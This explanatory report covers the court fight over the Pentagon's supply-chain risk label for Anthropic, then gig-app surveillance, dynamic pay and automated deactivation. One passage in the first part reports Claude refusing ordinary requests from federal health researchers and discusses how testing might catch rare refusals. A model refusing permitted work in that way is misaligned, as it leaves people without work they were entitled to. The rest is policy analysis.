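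The judges in Washington said they did not disagree with Lin's reading of the 2010 law, and the two laws do use different words. But the courts gave conflicting accounts of why the government acted, and they interpreted the same events differently. One of these events was a dispute over an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had "questioned" the use of Claude, and that Amodei had told the department before the label was applied that he had no objection.

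In the other event, Claude refused to answer some researchers at a federal health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic soon dealt with the problem. The majority took the refusal as evidence that Claude might refuse when lives were at stake.

Anthropic cannot access an installed model, but a refusal learned in training stays in the model, so the majority's worry has some force. Lin answered that the department tests each model before using it. If a model refuses one military request in 1,000, a test of 500 requests would miss this about 61% of the time (0.999^500), and a test of 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time. Careful testing can therefore greatly reduce the risk, but only for the kinds of request that the testers think of.

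Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She described the choice a contractor now faces as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She thought Congress intended the 2018 law for dangers like foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

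### Where the dispute stood in December 2026

The label under the 2018 law has applied since March, because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it during the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings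 since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. But RedState, which is not a critic of the administration, reports that Anthropic permits weapons development. Michael also said the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities". The Pentagon had relied on Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks failed.

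Other parts of the government have kept working with Anthropic. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted government security teams could use a newer version through Amazon's cloud service for American agencies.

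### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the department broke with Anthropic. In July, OpenAI said its defence contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology for mass domestic surveillance", no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and none for "high-stakes automated decisions", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

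On paper, these limits are at least as broad as the two that Anthropic refused to drop. They are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order that every AI contract must permit any lawful use. One possibility is that the clauses ban only what the law already bans, in which case a profile built from legal purchases might be allowed. Another is that the Pentagon decides what counts as "mass". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just won the work. If the terms are equivalent, Lin's finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism becomes more convincing. Settling these questions would require the full contract wording, not just a company's summary.

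Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Some employees of two of those suppliers, OpenAI and Google, shared the concerns and filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic.

### Using exclusion to remove a supplier's limits

A government has the right to choose what it buys, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The best argument for going further is that contractors also build Claude into products they sell to the department. Even if the Pentagon ended one contract, its systems could still contain a model with refusals that users did not know about. An official responsible for soldiers' lives has good reason to want to remove that risk, and the 2018 law allows it.

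The best argument against the government is that it did much more than stop buying from Anthropic. It threatened to apply the label unless Anthropic changed its terms, and then also tried to cut the company off from private customers. If a secretary can do this to any supplier that refuses, a contract limit lasts only as long as the secretary tolerates it. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members feared the same treatment.

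The pressure on Anthropic failed. The company kept both limits, and the Pentagon had to replace a model it had praised. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. A smaller company might have given in. If it earned 80% of its revenue from defence work and Anthropic's estimate applied to it, it would lose 40 to 80% of its total revenue. Even if no other company changes its terms out of fear, the Pentagon will end up with suppliers who accept its clause.

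It is also unclear how Anthropic could get the label lifted. The government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. She took this as an admission that signing on 27 February would not have prevented the label.

### Companies as a check on government

The strongest reason to let suppliers set limits follows from Tokson's point that automation removes people who might refuse or blow the whistle. If a model compiles the file on a union organiser, its maker may be one of the last outsiders able to refuse. The maker also knows better than most officials where the model fails. Anthropic's limits did not stop the government from finding another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

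On the other hand, nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Voters can replace a president and Congress can rewrite a law, but neither has much say in who runs a private AI company. A supplier that can train a model to refuse surveillance can also train it to refuse tasks that would hurt its owners or their friends, and Katsas's reasoning about motive would apply equally to a company with worse intentions. If every leading company adopted the same limit, a few boards would in effect make national policy. That too would concentrate power, and the forecasts of extreme concentration include company executives among those who might hold it. Company limits can also change quickly, as Anthropic showed when it gave up most of its own during the talks.

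The case for limits set by AI companies is stronger where Congress has not yet acted, and stronger for surveillance of citizens than for decisions in battle. Military commanders answer to a civilian government, but citizens whose profiles an agency has bought usually do not know the profiles exist, so they cannot complain. A statute on how agencies may buy and combine personal data would be better than either company's contract because it would bind every supplier and courts could enforce it, as they have enforced the 1976 law on tax records. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI.

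A contract clause is a weak safeguard in the meantime. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon's staff ask Claude to do, so if they had used it to profile Americans in bulk, the company would probably not have found out unless one of them had reported it.

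## Ride-hailing and delivery apps: monitoring, pay and deactivation

Ride-hailing and delivery companies monitor their workers and can cut off a source of income without any government taking part. Uber, DoorDash and their rivals use software to assign work, check how people do it, set their pay and dismiss them, which researchers call algorithmic management. The companies usually dismiss workers by blocking their accounts, which is known as deactivation. The threat of deactivation is a narrow form of coercion by exclusion, because a blocked worker loses one source of income but can still use a bank, a phone and a train.

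### From log-in to lock-out

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) examines seven companies in the United States, using their published policies and interviews with 95 workers. Six of the seven use facial verification, which compares a worker's selfie with the picture on file. The apps record a worker's location while she is online, and several keep recording it while running in the background. Uber, Lyft and Amazon Flex (Amazon's delivery app) also monitor how people drive. DoorDash logs every page a courier opens and every link she taps, and uses an outside firm to analyse her messages with customers.

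Uber matches drivers with passengers based partly on how likely each driver is to accept, judging by past behaviour. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, offers its best-paid orders to the shoppers with the highest average over their last 50 ratings. One Shipt shopper in Michigan received two ratings of four stars out of five. Shipt ignores each shopper's lowest rating, so if all her other ratings were fives, her average would still have been about 4.98. The following Sunday she earned less than $150, down from her usual $200, though a quiet day could explain part of the drop.

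Most of these companies no longer pay by a simple formula. Uber used to pay drivers for time and distance and keep a fixed commission. It now uses dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. One British driver told researchers that a passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Under the old 25% commission, he would have received £48.

| Step | What it depends on | Machine learning? |
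|---|---|---|
| Checking identity | A match between a selfie and a stored picture | Yes |
| Tracking | Location, driving and use of the app | Not for the recording itself |
| Offering jobs | Distance, ratings and the predicted chance of acceptance | Probably, for the prediction |
| Setting pay | Estimated time, distance, demand and undisclosed factors | Probably, but the companies keep the formula secret |
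| Suspending for suspected fraud | Unusual trips, such as long detours | Possibly |
| Removing for low ratings | An average below a fixed minimum | No |

AI plays its largest role in this process when the company decides what to offer each worker. Blocking an account for low ratings only requires comparing the worker's rating with a minimum.

### What British drivers earned

The best evidence on pay comes from Britain, where workers have a legal right to copies of the data companies hold on them. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to collect the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for drivers. Uber announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and seems to have extended it across the country by that summer.

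Drivers earned an average of £22.20 an hour in the year before the change and £19.06 in the year after, a fall of 14%. These figures are adjusted for inflation and include time spent waiting for jobs, but do not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs.

Longer waits account for most of the fall. If one counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, hourly pay fell by just 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. The two measures fit together like this:

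pay per hour online = pay per hour on jobs × share of time on jobs

Drivers therefore spent about 60% of their time on jobs before the change (22.20 / 37.01) and 53% after it (19.06 / 35.91). Had the share stayed at 60%, they would have earned about £21.54 an hour. Dynamic pricing may have lengthened the waits between jobs, for example if higher fares put passengers off. But drivers also complained that Uber was recruiting thousands of new drivers, which would have lengthened waits under any pay formula.

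Uber's median share of fares rose to 29%, and it took its largest shares from the most expensive trips. Uber says its share has stayed stable, and the average across trips did remain at 25%, but that average counts cheap and expensive trips equally. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%. Binns and colleagues estimate that, before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 for each hour a driver spent on trips after the change, up from £8.47 from 2020 to early 2022.

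Drivers also found it harder to guess what a job would pay. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on the next year's, scoring them on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 for 2024. Dynamic pay evidently follows a pattern, but a driver working alone would have to learn it without the researchers' pooled data.

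Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. Their volunteers were a tiny share of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers and had signed up with a campaign group, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Uber called the data incomplete and selective, according to Geekweek's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje*. The company has the complete records and could publish its own analysis.

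A newer estimate also suggests that drivers lost income, but Worker Info Exchange's international arm commissioned it for its case against Uber. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Oxera, an economics consultancy, found that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. That period begins about two years before dynamic pay launched in London, so the loss must partly reflect earlier changes to pay.

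In the United States, drivers seem to receive a smaller share. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. They kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar in Uber's early years and about 60 cents after it cut pay ahead of its 2019 share offering (Sellers, 2026, *Your next performance management system might work like Uber*). Sherman found that by 2026 Uber was keeping more than half of the fare in many cities. Three drivers are too few to support a national figure, but a Consumer Reports investigation also found that Uber and Lyft keep 43% to 49.5% of fares (Jalopnik, *Here's What Consumer Reports Found Out*). Uber calculates its share after deducting insurance and other fees, which makes that share look smaller.

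### A price for each driver

Drivers fear that Uber is learning the lowest fare each of them will accept, which economists call a reservation wage. Kola Oba, a driver in London, says Uber offered him £23 for a job and a colleague £27 for the same one. He thinks he was offered less because he had often taken cheap trips. If Uber knew that Oba would accept £23 and his colleague would refuse anything under £27, it could save £4 by giving Oba the job. Uber could then pay the least to the drivers who most need the money.

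Uber told The Guardian that location data, promotions and testing explain such gaps, and that a driver's history does not (The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*). But its chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting "different trips to different drivers", based partly on their behaviour. Both statements could be true if Uber prices each trip the same for every driver but uses a driver's history to choose which trips to show her. A driver who often accepts low-paying trips could then be shown more of them and earn less, even though Uber never set a different price for her.

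The lawsuit, which Worker Info Exchange's international arm filed in Amsterdam in September 2026, covers about 241,000 drivers. It argues that Uber's pay and allocation systems break the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. A good test would compare simultaneous offers for the same trip to drivers with different records of accepting low-paid work. Uber has the data for this, but drivers see only their own offers.

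### Drivers blocked by mistake

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to block drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator found that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal. It said Uber had not properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review.

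Uber will appeal the fine. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (CNA's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure excludes the fraud suspensions, which the fine also covers.

Outsiders don't know how often companies wrongly deactivate workers. In Human Rights Watch's survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, 40 had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of them said the company had eventually cleared them. About a third of the 40 had received no explanation, and more than a third could not work out how to appeal. The sample is not representative, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But innocent workers who gave up on an appeal would not count as cleared.

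Even a short suspension can do lasting harm. Favor, a Texas delivery company, suspended a courier whom Human Rights Watch calls Lucy M., accusing her of failing to complete a delivery. She sent photographs and location data to prove she had completed it. Favor restored her account after a week, but by then she had fallen behind on her rent.

Identity checks also produce errors. A British union, the IWGB, has documented at least 35 Uber drivers who lost their accounts apparently because the face software failed to recognise them. In 2019 American government scientists found that such software wrongly rejected women and darker-skinned people more often than men and lighter-skinned people. Even if the software wrongly rejected only one genuine selfie in 1,000, it would reject about 100 genuine drivers a day if 100,000 drivers each took one daily. A driver who worked 250 days a year would have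 a 22% chance of at least one wrong rejection. The harm depends on how soon someone with the authority to reverse the decision reviews the case. Most workers in the United States have to appeal through the app or by email to call-centre staff who have little such authority.

### Whether workers can leave

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that private power threatens people's rights most when a service is important to their lives, hard to replace, opaque and without effective review. He is writing about large AI companies, but the test also suits delivery apps, which have opaque pay formulas and weak appeals. How important an app is and how easily it can be replaced vary a great deal between workers.

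Most people who do app work do it as a sideline. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, 31% of current or recent platform workers in the United States said it was their main job, as did 42% of those with lower incomes. Nearly half said that controlling their own schedule was a major reason for doing it. In January 2026 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that six Uber drivers were self-employed, because they had invested in their own cars, chose their hours and could refuse trips (Liberal.gr). A student who drives on Saturdays can easily turn down a bad offer, but a driver who has borrowed money for a car still has to make the payments after Uber blocks her.

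Workers can also use several apps, but they have few to choose from and the companies reward loyalty. Uber had 76% of American ride-hailing sales in early 2024, and Lyft had nearly all the rest. DoorDash, which handled about two thirds of American meal deliveries in early 2024, has been testing a scheme that gives its best-paid orders to couriers who accept at least 70% of offers and complete 100 deliveries in 30 days. A courier who splits 150 deliveries evenly between DoorDash and a rival in that period completes only 75 on DoorDash, so she does not qualify for those orders.

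The companies' power therefore looks coercive for the minority of workers who depend on one app, and closer to ordinary bargaining for everyone else. A company can also pressure a worker without closing her account, by sending her fewer jobs, and she may not know whether the cause is her rating or a slow evening.

### Organising without a common rate

Setting pay individually probably makes it harder for drivers to act together. A cut to a standard rate gives every driver the same complaint at once. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in Britain, 93 of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years earned less per hour, but 21 earned more. Drivers could not easily compare Uber's share either, because Uber stopped showing them the passenger's fare and bars them from asking, though since the end of 2024 it has shown them a weekly average. In China, by contrast, the health codes gave so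 many people the same grievance that it helped to bring about large street protests.

The companies also hold records they could use against organisers. A database query could list everyone who usually works on Fridays but logged off on the Friday of a strike. There is little evidence that companies have used app data this way. Human Rights Watch warns that employers can monitor attempts to organise, and researchers it consulted said many workers were reluctant to answer surveys for fear of retaliation. Some may therefore avoid organising even if the companies are not monitoring them. Most American platform workers also lack a federal right to bargain collectively, because the companies class them as independent contractors.

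### Europe's directive and Washington state's law

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, requires companies to tell workers how automated systems monitor and evaluate them, and to consult workers' representatives before making major changes to these systems. Workers can contest significant decisions and ask for a person to review them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm. Companies may not collect data on workers who are off duty, monitor their private conversations or try to predict whether they will join a union (Human Rights Watch, *EU*, 2026).

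The EU directive also bars companies from processing data on workers' emotional state or using biometric data to identify them, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025). The ban on identification may not end selfie checks, because comparing a worker with her own stored picture is different from searching a database for an unknown face.

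Under the directive, the law also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that a company directs and controls her work, and the company has to prove otherwise. How the app manages her in practice matters more than what her contract says (The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026)).

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Of the 27, only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so (Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026)). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight countries, including Germany, had not published even a draft, and suspects that some hope the EU will weaken the directive. The European Commission can take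 late governments to court. Spain and Belgium already protected some workers through their own presumptions of employment, introduced in 2021 and 2023 (Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*).

The Dutch fine was based on the GDPR, so European workers already had some protection against automated dismissal. But the fine came four years after the period it covers, and it did not itself compensate any driver. A right to prompt human review could help sooner if reviewers have the time and authority to disagree with the software. Without that time and authority, review becomes a formality, as it did when US immigration officials named one employee as the investigator in 1.28 million cases.

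Washington state took a different approach in 2022 with a law that treats platform workers as independent contractors but guarantees them minimum pay, paid sick leave and a process for appealing suspensions. That appeal may help a driver whom the software has blocked by mistake more than a long dispute over whether she is an employee. Employment status matters more if she is injured or wants to bargain collectively.

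Companies can also influence the rules that limit them. In 2019 California passed a law making app drivers employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates then spent more than $200 million, a record for a ballot initiative in the state, on a 2020 measure that exempted them from the law. Voters approved the measure, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

### Where company and state power meet

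A company's power over its workers is narrower than a state's. Uber cannot jail a driver or stop her from leaving the country, and it wants cheap and reliable trips, not political loyalty. A blocked driver may find other work the next day, while an Iranian whose phone line is cut off also loses access to her bank and the courts' website. Yet drivers cannot vote out a company's managers, and outside Europe they often have no right to see the records behind a decision about them.

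A ride-hailing company holds drivers' names, photographs, identity documents, payment details and movements, which police would otherwise have to collect themselves. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending such data on European drivers to servers in the United States without adequate protection. In some cases the data included criminal and medical records (DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection* (2024)). The case is not evidence that any American agency asked for the data.

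Marciniak notes that seemingly competing services may depend on the same cloud provider, so a government with power over that provider could disrupt them all at once, a risk the International Criminal Court faced with American software.

Governments already ask employers to help find people, as Moscow's mayor did with conscripts. Couriers and drivers may have no fixed workplace, but a few app companies could give the government their current locations as well as their names.
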